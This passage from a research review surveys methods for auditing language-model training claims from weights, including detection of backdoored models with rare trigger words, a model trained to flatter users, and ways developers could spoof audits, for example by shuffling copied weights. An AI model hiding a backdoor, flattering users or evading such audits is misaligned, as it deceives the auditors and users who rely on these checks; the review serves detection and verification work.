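A high AUC also does not provide a threshold for judging a single suspect model. Changing the learning rate, the number of steps or the adapter size barely changed the order of the scores but shifted their values. To decide whether a score of 0.3 was suspicious, the auditor would need to know what scores harmless training produces under similar settings.

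A more serious limit is that TRACE can only measure resemblance to the behaviours in its banks. The researchers tested it on backdoored models, which had learned to give toxic answers only when a prompt contained a rare trigger word. The AUC was 0.232, so backdoored models usually scored lower than clean ones. The training was harmful, but it changed the weights in ways that the harmful-compliance bank did not represent. Adding 24 backdoored reference models for each base raised the AUC to 0.721, but slightly worsened detection of ordinary harmful fine-tuning in two of four tests. A low score is therefore evidence against only the kind of harmful training that the bank represents.

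### Reading the subject of narrow training

A reference bank requires the auditor to guess in advance what the developer might have done. Other methods try to discover the subject of the training without that guess. Chen's group cited *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) as evidence on narrow training. The method in that paper compares activations, so it measures changes in the model's internal behavior and does not measure weight changes directly.

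They run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and record the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. They subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences over the passages, which gives one list of numbers for each position. They turn each list into words in two ways. They insert it into a model in place of a token's activations and see which words the model predicts. They also add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model generates text, which makes the text resemble the training data. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and the resulting words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger".

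Minder's group gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both models five times. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of 33 models. An agent that could only question the models, but could do so 50 times, succeeded for 39 per cent. Both agents were worse at identifying the details of the training. The agent with the activation results earned one of the top two of five grades for 30 per cent of the models, and the other agent did so for 1 per cent.

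The method does not need the exact model that the training started from. Five of the training sets were used to teach false facts to chat models. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared the resulting models with the base models from before chat training. The short, narrow training on false facts apparently left a more visible mark than the much broader chat training before it.

These traces are readable largely because the training data is narrow. If every example concerns cake baking, a model can improve its predictions by favouring baking even on unrelated text. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten training examples greatly reduced the readable traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent could reliably name the general topic at most. Broad chat training left few traces or none. Commercial post-training usually covers many subjects, so this method would probably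 reveal little about it.

By contrast, TRACE still worked when 90 per cent or more of a large and varied training set was ordinary data. The two groups tested different models, but a plausible reason for the difference is that checking for one known effect is easier than describing an unknown one. *Same Fix, Different Weights* is consistent with this explanation. Claude received the weights of three pairs of small Gemma models, where one model in each pair had learned to flatter its users, and picked the right model in all six attempts. (In the study that this work replicated, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in all four.) With only three pairs, Claude's success may be partly luck. When Claude instead had to name the language on which three text models were trained, it answered "English" every time, although one had learned Python code and another Japanese in Roman letters.

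### The main directions of change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, also look for unknown training effects, but start from the weights. They break ΔW down by singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes one direction into its output, u. The parts are ordered by size, σ. In every layer, two matrices write into the running list of numbers. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 largest parts from each, assuming that the largest changes correspond to the main new behaviours.

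They then feed ordinary conversations to the model and record how closely its activations align with each direction u. If a later input produces an alignment outside the recorded range, it may have activated something that the fine-tuning added. In eight of nine experiments with backdoored models, this method flagged at least 93 per cent of the responses to prompts with the trigger, and less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations caused false alarms. In the ninth, it flagged two-thirds, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations. However, the method detects a backdoor only when someone uses it, so an auditor who does not have the trigger would not detect it this way.

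To learn about training more generally, the researchers ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. For each direction, an AI model summarised the conversations that aligned with it most and least. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. Qwen did use emoji more often, in 50 per cent of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26 and 6 per cent for the other two.

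OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check their results against 3,000 examples from it. Three directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. No direction concerned political content, which made up 2 to 4 per cent. Mathematics made up 5 to 8 per cent of the data but only 1.5 per cent of the directions. The researchers suggest that a model can be trained on data without its behaviour changing much, and note that OLMo remained poor at mathematics. The number of directions is therefore a bad guide to the amount of data, and an auditor who finds no direction for a subject has weak evidence that the developer left it out.

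### The fainter marks of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually changes weights much less than SFT does. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that updates from SFT and distillation were 10 to 100 times as large. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also reports clearly smaller changes from reinforcement learning in two Qwen models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two training runs, on models with 14 and 32 billion weights, in which no weight moved by more than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of its matrix.

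However, a small update does not identify the training method, since a short SFT run with a low learning rate would also produce one. The size of the update also does not show how much reinforcement learning took place. *PRISM* (2026) followed two models over 960 steps and found that most of the weight change came in the first 200 to 400, after which the distance from the starting weights levelled off.

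The fraction of weights that stay exactly the same is another possible sign of the training objective, though it does not always distinguish reinforcement learning from SFT. Mukherjee's group found that this fraction was high after reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the pattern in more recent models, with 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 19 per cent after SFT. However, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists an SFT model with 60 per cent of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement-learning model with only 47 per cent.

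Much of this effect comes from rounding. Developers commonly store weights in the bfloat16 format, which has so few digits that the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If training adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the stored weight does not change. When Zhu's group raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights began to change, and they cite other work in which the effect mostly vanished when the weights were stored with more digits. The share of unchanged weights also depends on how "unchanged" is defined. For one public model, DeepScaleR, Zhu and colleagues counted only exactly equal weights as unchanged and got 54 per cent. Wu, Li and colleagues ignored changes below 0.00001 and got 77 per cent for DeepScaleR, compared with the same base model.

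A more promising sign is how training changes a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its inputs. *ISO* (2026) compared an SFT model and a reinforcement-learning model made from the same base, Qwen2.5-14B. SFT changed the singular values of most types of matrix by about 1 per cent, and those of the attention output matrices by about 40 per cent, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. The difference remained after adjusting for the size of the update, so it doesn't only reflect reinforcement learning's smaller changes. However, the paper compared only one model of each kind, and the SFT data came from a teacher model. Without repeated runs and tests of other SFT recipes, an auditor can't tell how often SFT would also leave the singular values almost unchanged.

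Cai and colleagues reduced the update from reinforcement learning to its largest part, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, rescaled it to the size of the whole update and added it to the base model. On average, this recovered about 99 per cent of the trained model's reasoning performance. The same reduction did not work for SFT or distillation. The result can be consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the updates have nearly full rank, because rank is the number of nonzero parts, regardless of their size. An update with one large part and a thousand tiny ones has a rank of 1,001, even if the large part produces nearly all of the effect.

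An auditor could repeat this test on a suspect model, and a failure would count against a claim that the model was trained only with reinforcement learning. A pass would be less informative, because a model trained by SFT with a rank-1 LoRA adapter would also pass. Its update has only one part per matrix, so the reduced model would be identical to the full one.

These signs at best separate reinforcement learning from SFT. Identifying what a model learned through reinforcement learning looks harder. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same base model with different data and algorithms. For any two of them, about 58 per cent of the weights changed in at least one were changed in both, compared with about 43 per cent expected by chance. They concluded that the base model largely determines which weights change, whatever the data or recipe. The location of the changes is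 therefore weak evidence of which data or recipe was used.

The directions of the changes are hardly more helpful. Wu, Li and colleagues compared pairs of models that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning from the same base, and found that their updates were nearly orthogonal (had inner products close to zero) in almost every layer. Updates can be orthogonal even when they overlap in location. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) change the same two weights, but their inner product is 0. TRACE depends on models with the same training objective having similar updates, so near-orthogonality suggests that a reference bank of reinforcement-learning models may work poorly. Such a bank could still work, since TRACE was able to use LoRA references to rank models whose weights had all been trained, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless training was almost orthogonal between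 LoRA and full training for three of the four base models.

Reinforcement learning can leave a strong trace in a model's weights when it teaches something very specific. It produced the backdoors in five of the models that Zhong and Raghunathan examined, and the method flagged over 99 per cent of the triggered responses.

### Planted preferences

Companies often promise not to train on documents that users upload. An auditor who can influence the training data can test such a promise, usually by planting a random string of text in some documents and later checking whether the model assigns that string an unusually high probability. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) found that this barely works for reinforcement learning. The AUC was 0.54, close to guessing, because the training rewards a way of answering and does not teach the model to reproduce the text.

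They therefore planted a preference. Their documents contained a rare marker, and their feedback favoured answers with an odd stylistic feature, such as a certain sequence of emoji, whenever the marker was present. If the company trained on the documents, the model should become slightly more likely to use that feature when the marker is present. The researchers trained 100 small models to answer questions and another 100 to summarise meetings. They used the documents to train half of the models, and 1 per cent of the examples carried the planted preference. The AUC was 0.756 for answering questions and 0.762 for summarising meetings.

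On question answering, the test caught 67 per cent of the violations at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. It missed the rest because reinforcement learning passed only about 17 to 23 per cent of the effect on to the final model, even though the reward model, which grades answers during training, had learned the preference strongly. The signal disappeared when fewer than one example in a thousand was planted.

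This test uses a model's output probabilities and needs no access to its weights, but the auditor has to act before training begins. Nobody has yet shown that ΔW would reveal the same planted preference. The preference shows only weakly in the model's behaviour, which suggests that it would be hard to find in ΔW without references made for the purpose.

### Post-training claims that an auditor could test

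This kind of access is best suited to testing the claim that SFT did not teach a specified behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests. The auditor must be able to train models that show the behaviour from the same base model, and the forbidden data must make up at least a few per cent of the fine-tuning data. A high score could refute the claim, while a low score would support it only for the behaviour in the reference bank and for shares of forbidden data that the test can detect.

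The method of Minder and colleagues could also test a claim that a model was fine-tuned on one narrow subject, since it would often reveal the subject. If a developer declared only medical data but the model's activations shifted towards risky investments, the shift would contradict the claim. If the developer declared a broad mixture, finding no clear subject would support the claim only weakly.

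SFT and reinforcement learning often differ in the size of the update, the unchanged weights and the singular values, but no one has measured how often an auditor would confuse the two across many training recipes. Telling them apart is harder if the developer used both. If the SFT stage moved the weights 50 times as far as a later reinforcement learning stage, ΔW would look almost exactly like the product of SFT alone, and a claim that there was no reinforcement learning would be very difficult to refute.

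No one has demonstrated a way to use ΔW to verify more detailed claims about reinforcement learning, such as the algorithm, the number of steps or the set of problems, or to verify that post-training excluded a particular document.

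## The statistics of a match or a mismatch

Each of these methods gives the auditor a number, such as a TRACE score of 0.3 or a similarity of 0.57. To use the number as evidence about the developer's claim, the auditor needs to know how often it would arise if the claim were true and how often if it were false. For example, the accusation that Upstage had copied weights for its Solar model began with a high similarity score, but it proved to be a false alarm.

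### From a score to a probability

Suppose a test flags a claim as false whenever a score crosses some threshold. The false positive rate is the proportion of true claims that the test flags, and the sensitivity is the proportion of false claims that it flags. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the claim is false than if it is true:

- after a flag: sensitivity / false positive rate
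- after a pass: (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false positive rate)

Multiplying the odds that the claim was false before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose a regulator audits 200 models, and the developers of 10 of them (5 per cent) have misdeclared their training. The test has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. On average, it flags 9 of the 10 misdeclared models and 9.5 of the 190 correctly declared ones. Although a flag has a likelihood ratio of 18, a flagged developer is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. Of the 181.5 models that pass, only one (about 0.6 per cent) is misdeclared.

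That reassurance holds only if developers don't try to defeat the test. Spoofing means making a false claim pass, either by hiding a real signature or by producing a false one. If spoofing cuts the test's sensitivity to 30 per cent, 7 misdeclared models pass along with the 180.5 honest ones. A pass then lowers the chance of a false declaration only from 5 per cent to about 3.7 per cent.

The false accusations in this example come from the 5 per cent false positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) studied membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It argued that researchers should judge tests by their sensitivity at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent or less, and most earlier tests did poorly by this standard. At 0.1 per cent, the regulator would expect about one false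 accusation in every five rounds of 200 audits.

Showing that a false-alarm rate is that low requires testing many honest models. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing lineage test, which compares models' outputs, to 160 models derived from 16 base models. The test linked 146 of them to their true base and raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons with the wrong base. Taken at face value, these counts give a positive result a likelihood ratio of about 2,200. But one false alarm in 2,400 is also compatible with a true rate nearly five times as high, which would reduce the ratio to about 460. The comparisons also reuse the same 160 models and 16 bases, so they provide less information than 2,400 independent pairs would.

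A test that has produced no false positives may still have a false positive rate above zero. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which calibrates a test of who owns a model, reports no false positives in 100 responses from each of several models, but uses an upper bound for the rate. At 95 per cent confidence, that bound is about 3 per cent, because a test with a 3 per cent rate would complete 100 trials without an error about one time in twenty.

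### An exact test for shared weights

When testing whether two models started from independent random weights, an auditor can calculate the false positive rate exactly, without a collection of honest models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses independence as the null hypothesis, the assumption that a test tries to reject. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if that assumption is true.

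The test uses a symmetry in a neural network's starting weights. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network with thousands of hidden units. If two of these units swap places, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the model computes exactly the same function. Because the starting weights are random, every order of the units is equally likely, and the usual training algorithms apply the same rule to every unit. Training was therefore just as likely to produce the reordered model as the original. If a second model is independent of the first, it should be no more similar to the original than to a reordered copy.

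In the simplest version, Zhu's group made 99 reordered copies of one model and measured the distance from each copy's weights to the other model's. If the original is closer than all 99 copies, p is 0.01. The same reasoning gives the 1/(k + 1) limit on reruns, but making a reordered copy takes almost no computation, whereas a rerun requires training a model again.

A faster version pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 usually pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random order, and Spearman's correlation between the paired positions follows a known distribution. This gives a p-value for each layer. The layers' p-values are independent under the null hypothesis, so Fisher's method can combine them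 by comparing

−2 × Σ ln p

with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per layer. Two layers with p = 0.05 each give a combined p of about 0.017, and a typical 7B model has 32 layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the p-values were too small to store in a computer's standard number format. Llama-2's p-values against four unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. Comparing the models' outputs directly would have been misleading, because the outputs of the related CodeLlama differ more from Llama-2's than those of the unrelated Amber do.

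Meta's LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B have a spectral similarity of 0.92, but the independence test showed no sign of shared weights (p = 0.60 using weights and 0.25 using activations). Probably their spectra are similar because of something else the models have in common, such as their design or training.

The test is not meant to detect whether two models were trained the same way. Zhu's group trained two OLMo models on the same data with the same algorithm, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. At four points during training, the p-values from the weights were between 0.64 and 0.82. Models count as independent in this test even if one learned from the other's outputs. As a result, the p-values remain exact whatever data either developer used, and the test cannot show which data that was.

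A developer can defeat the exact test by copying a model and then shuffling its hidden units. A second version of the test is designed to withstand this. It pairs the units twice, each time using a different set of activations, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Any such shuffle should rearrange both sets in the same way. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. Neither version can distinguish a model descended from the other from two models descended from a third.

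Li and colleagues use a third model from the same family to work out which of two models is the parent of the other. Suppose a parent is at the point (0, 0) and two of its fine-tuned children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to its two children are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the other child are only 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent. This rule was right in 95.3 per cent of decisions about parents and children in 16 families of language models.

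### A similarity score with known reference points

Where no exact test exists, an auditor can measure a score on pairs of models whose relationship is known. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) did this with 32 models in *TokenPrint*. They gave each model 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 tokens that ranked highest as the next token at a layer near the end of the network. Their score is the number of tokens on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged over the prompts. Two lists of 20 that share 10 tokens score 10/30, or 0.33. The score measures what models predict, not how their parts connect, but researchers could calibrate a connectivity score in the same way.

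Two models may favour some of the same tokens whatever the prompt, especially if they have the same tokenizer. Wu's group estimated this background overlap by comparing one model's list for one prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt. Subtracting the background gives the excess similarity.

| Relationship | Raw score | Excess similarity | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same data, without shared weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
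| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two sizes from one family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The pairs in the first row are drawn from three sizes of Pythia. The two models in each pair share no weights, yet they score at least as high as fine-tuned models do against their own base models. A high score therefore cannot show that a developer copied weights.

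A match may show something about training data. Different organisations trained Pythia, Cerebras-GPT and RWKV on the Pile, a large public collection of text. On the models' final outputs, the excess similarity between Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, which has a different tokenizer and training recipe, was 0.35. For Pythia and RWKV, which is not a transformer, it was 0.43. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.15. The comparisons of Qwen models left open whether a shared tokenizer explained their similarity, but a tokenizer cannot fully explain the similarity here. These results are therefore some of the better evidence that shared data alone can make models similar, though they come from one dataset and the figures are group averages.

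Scores for related pairs, meaning those in the same lineage group, overlap considerably with scores for other pairs, and the AUC for telling the two apart was 0.86. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5 per cent false positive rate would detect about 45 per cent of the related pairs, and one with a 0.1 per cent rate would detect about 6 per cent. Wu and colleagues recommend the method for comparing models and suggesting hypotheses, not as standalone proof of a training history.

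### Why training regimes lack an exact test

The independence test concerns only lineage, and tracing lineage is also TokenPrint's main practical use so far. Nobody has a comparable null distribution for the claim that a developer used one training method rather than another. Zhu and colleagues can calculate p-values because random starting weights have a symmetry that survives training. Developers do not choose between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at random, and reordering a model's weights does not show what the other method would have produced.

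Some claims about data do involve a known random process. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model tends to memorize later examples slightly better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the correlation between an example's position in the training order and the probability that a model assigns to it. If the model is unrelated to that training run, the expected correlation is zero. Real correlations are between 0.001 and 0.1, but a correlation of 0.01 over a million examples is ten standard deviations from zero.

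This test contradicted a published claim about training. According to EleutherAI's documentation page *pythia 12b deduped v0*, each size of Pythia model comes in two versions, one trained on the full Pile and one on a deduplicated copy. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the 2.8B model labelled as deduplicated had very probably been trained on the full Pile (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). The test required the order of the training data, which EleutherAI had published, so an auditor with only the weights could not have run it.

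The false positive rate is much harder to determine for an ordinary text that nobody placed at random. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability of a positive result over repeated training runs that leave the text out. Outsiders do not know the rest of a commercial model's training data and could not afford the runs. Many researchers instead apply the test to other texts that were certainly not in the training data, but this measures a different rate. Suppose the test gives a positive result for a text on half of all models trained without it, but never for the comparison texts. The comparison would suggest a false positive rate of zero when the true rate is 50 per cent.

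They also point out that a text can influence a model without being in its training data. A model trained without the Harry Potter books would still assign their sentences a higher probability than the same sentences with a different hero, because it would have learned from reviews and fan pages on the web. One solution they favour is to plant a random string, as described earlier, so that the false positive rate is known in advance. If the string is a nine-digit number in an article, a model that was not trained on the article has a 1 per cent chance of ranking that number among its top 1 per cent of possible numbers.

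### Refuting a claim and confirming it

A result far outside the rerun band can refute a specific claim even if the auditor doesn't know what the developer did. A match is weaker evidence, because other training regimes can produce the same result. For example, in their work on spectral signatures, Zhang and colleagues found nearly identical spectra in Llama-3.1 and the Tulu 3 model built on it. A match with Llama-3.1 would therefore be consistent with either three stages of post-training or none.

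The auditor may not have thought of the regime that the developer used. Suppose that, before the test, the claimed regime has a 60 per cent chance of being the true one, a rival has 30 per cent, and a regime that the auditor has overlooked has 10 per cent. The claimed and overlooked regimes each produce a match 95 per cent of the time, and the rival does so 10 per cent of the time. After a match, an auditor who considers only the first two will give the claim a probability of 95 per cent. The correct probability is 82 per cent, and the overlooked regime has almost 14 per cent. Measuring the same signature more precisely could eliminate the rival, but the claim would still be only six times as likely as the overlooked regime. To distinguish them, the auditor needs a different signature, or records.

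Methods that pick the best match from a list will pick one even when the right answer is missing. Wu and colleagues used TokenPrint to look for the base models of five distilled models, and the true base was always among the top two candidates. When they removed the true base from the list, the method put another model from the same developer first every time. When they removed the close relatives too, the leading candidate was usually less than 1 per cent ahead of the next. A lead that small could be a sign that the right answer is missing, but nobody has yet established how small it must be.

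The false positive rate also depends on the reference population, the set of honest models on which the auditor measures it. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership tests often wrongly flag texts that closely resemble real training examples. An accused developer could use those errors to discredit the auditor, even if the test does well on average.

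Training regimes raise the same difficulty, because honest developers train their models in different ways and this affects the scores. TRACE scores, for instance, shift with the learning rate. Suppose that the false positive rate in the regulator's audit is 5 per cent overall but 40 per cent for models trained with an unusually high learning rate. For such a model, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 instead of 18, and raises the chance that its developer misdeclared the training only from 5 to about 11 per cent. The regulator should compare the model with honest models trained in a similar way. But requiring a closer resemblance to the audited model leaves fewer reference models, so the regulator's estimate of the false positive rate is less precise. The developer also has to be truthful about the learning rate, or the regulator will choose the wrong reference models.

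### Small models and earlier models as substitutes

The best reference population for a claim about a regime would be many reruns of the claimed recipe. Repeating the pre-training of a frontier model that many times isn't feasible, but researchers have done it for small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied fifty pre-training runs. An auditor might therefore hope to estimate the band from small models trained by the same recipe, or from the developer's earlier models.

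A partial rerun did help in the Pythia case. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes a follow-up that restarted the 2.8B model's training from its published starting weights, using the full Pile in some runs and the deduplicated version in others. In every set-up tested with both, the full Pile brought the rerun closer to the published model. In the best set-up, the cosine similarities were 0.999994 for the full Pile and 0.999992 for the deduplicated version. In a control using a 70M model from the same series, whose declared training data nobody doubted, the declared data also gave the closer match. The gap grew with training, and after 1,000 steps the similarities were 0.933 for the declared data and 0.922 for the alternative.

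The author called this evidence "convincing but not conclusive", which seems right. Changing how the GPUs grouped their calculations affected the distance from the published model more than changing the dataset did, so only comparisons within one set-up were useful. The 70M control showed that the method could identify the right dataset, but it did not provide a rerun band for the 2.8B model. The follow-up also relied on starting weights, data and code that commercial developers rarely publish.

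Whether a small model's band applies to a large one depends on how the signature changes with size. Wu and colleagues measured how well the tokens a model favours three-quarters of the way through its layers agree with its final choices. In Pythia, where every size had the same data and recipe, agreement was almost constant (0.45, 0.47 and 0.44 for models with 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion weights). In Alibaba's Qwen3 series, it fell from 0.39 in the 0.6B model to 0.01 in the 32B model. Small models may therefore be a good guide to large ones when the recipe stays the same, but developers often adjust the recipe as models grow.

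Researchers could test small substitutes on open models before an auditor relies on them. Kuditipudi and colleagues used three 1B and three 7B versions of OLMo 2. Within each size, the versions differ in the order of the last 50 billion training tokens. If the spread of a connectivity signature among the 1B models predicted the spread among the 7B models, small substitutes would look more credible. The check would be rough, with only three models per size, and would cover only about the last 1 per cent of pre-training.

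A developer's earlier models already exist, so using them requires no new training, but they are probably a worse substitute. They differ in data, size and method as well as in chance effects, so their spread is likely to be wider than that of true reruns, and a test based on it would miss more false claims. They may also share the practice the auditor wants to detect. If a company trained every generation on a competitor's outputs without declaring it, a new model trained the same way would look normal beside its predecessors. An auditor could use the earlier models safely only after verifying their training in some other way.

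For frontier pre-training, small models and earlier models can show which signatures are worth measuring, but they cannot yet provide a false positive rate precise enough to support an accusation.

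## Public disputes over where a model came from

In two recent disputes, outsiders compared a new model's weights with an older model's and accused a company of falsely claiming to have trained the new model from scratch. Both accusations concerned lineage, which is what weight comparisons are best suited to determining, and each relied mainly on a single high similarity score.

### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

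Upstage unveiled Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025 as its entry in a South Korean government project to build independent national models. Five teams were competing, and the government planned to eliminate one in January. Entrants had to train their models from scratch. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry judged this by technical evidence such as random starting weights and a complete record of training, and any reuse of pre-trained weights would disqualify a model.

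On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters and found a similarity of 96.8 per cent in certain sections. LayerNorm rescales a transformer's running list of numbers to a standard size, then multiplies each number by a learned weight. Solar Open's list has 4,096 numbers, so each LayerNorm step has 4,096 weights. These weights start at 1 and usually stay positive during training.

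Ko used cosine similarity, which can be very high for unrelated lists of positive numbers. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.8, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, even though the first rises steadily while the second falls and then rises. The products of their matching entries add up to 3.00, and their vector lengths multiply to 3.04, so the cosine is 3.00/3.04. It is high because all the numbers are close to 1, which makes both lists point in nearly the same direction as (1, 1, 1).

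Subtracting each list's mean removes this shared direction. Both means are 1.0, so the lists become (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). The products are now −0.01, 0 and 0.01, which add to zero, so the cosine is zero. The cosine after this subtraction is Pearson's correlation, which compares only how the numbers vary around their means.

The same thing happens with long lists. If two unrelated lists each have a standard deviation of 18 per cent of their mean, their expected cosine is about 1/(1 + 0.18²), or 0.97. Ko's figure could therefore easily have arisen without copying.

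Upstage responded the next day by holding and livestreaming a meeting at its Seoul office for about 70 people from industry and government. According to Digital Today, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints. The material included loss curves, which track a model's prediction error during training. Solar Open's error started high and fell gradually, as it should when training begins from random weights. A copy of GLM-4.5-Air would normally have started with a much lower error, at least if it had kept GLM's tokenizer.

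Solar Open's tokenizer was quite different from GLM's. Kim said that Solar Open's had 196,000 tokens and GLM's about 150,000, and that they shared only about 80,000, or 41 per cent of Solar Open's. Tokenizers from the same family generally share more than 70 per cent, according to Kim. The small overlap makes a simple copy less likely, but a developer can give a copied model a new tokenizer.

Kim also made a weaker argument, that the LayerNorm weights made up only about 0.0004 per cent of the model and the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different from other models. The first figure is right. Solar Open has 48 layers with two LayerNorm steps each, which gives 393,216 LayerNorm weights out of 102.6 billion. But Ko's comparison had not covered the remaining weights, so it could not show that they were different.

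Ko also claimed that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without credit, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Kim answered that GLM's training code was not public, so Upstage could not have reused it. Upstage had used open-source code for running the model, and it corrected the licence notice for that code.

The two models do have similar designs. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a design with 128 experts, of which eight are active for any token, plus one that is always active, and acknowledges that it stays close to the designs of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Two companies can use the same design and still train their weights independently.

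On 3 January, Ko apologised to Kim and others in the industry, explaining that it had seemed right to raise the matter quickly, before further checks. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* then corrected the technical argument. It gives the original similarity as 0.99 instead of the 96.8 per cent in press reports, but both figures have the same weakness. It also adds two comparisons that the accusation lacked, one with INTELLECT-3, which its developer had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and one with Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent Microsoft model. The table shows each pair's results at the layer where its cosine similarity was highest.

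| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tuned model and its source | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar Open therefore resembled GLM no more than Phi did. Sionic also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM, in case copied layers had moved. Pearson's correlation averaged 0.013 for layers in the same position and 0.011 for layers in different positions. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, some set of matching layers should have had clearly higher correlations than the rest.

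INTELLECT-3's perfect score would have meant little if its developer had frozen the LayerNorm weights during fine-tuning. But Sionic found that more than 90 per cent of them had changed in the first three layers, though fewer than 10 per cent had changed beyond the thirteenth. The pattern can therefore survive at least this fairly light kind of training. Much longer training might alter it more, and a developer could reset the weights. Sionic concluded that LayerNorm weights alone cannot establish whether one model derives from another, and recommended broader methods such as HuRef and REEF.

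The correction removed the evidence for copying, but the evidence that Upstage had trained from scratch came from its logs and checkpoints. The people at the meeting saw these records but did not repeat any of the training. KoreaTechDesk reported that the ministry would carry out another round of verification.

Some of Upstage's declared figures can be checked against one another. The company reported 480 Nvidia B200 chips, a three-month schedule and 20 trillion training tokens, with 12 billion weights active for each token. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so the run would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a sixth of the 8 × 10²⁴ or so that the chips could perform in 90 days at their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. This makes Upstage's account plausible but does not prove it.

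### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025 and said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI published a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The alleged method was upcycling, in which a developer copies an ordinary model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continues training.

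Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) used a very simple signature in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each layer's query, key, value and output attention matrices, which gave four profiles per model, each with one number per layer. To compare two models, they rescaled every profile to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, stretched the shorter profiles if the models had different numbers of layers, and calculated Pearson's correlation between their profiles.

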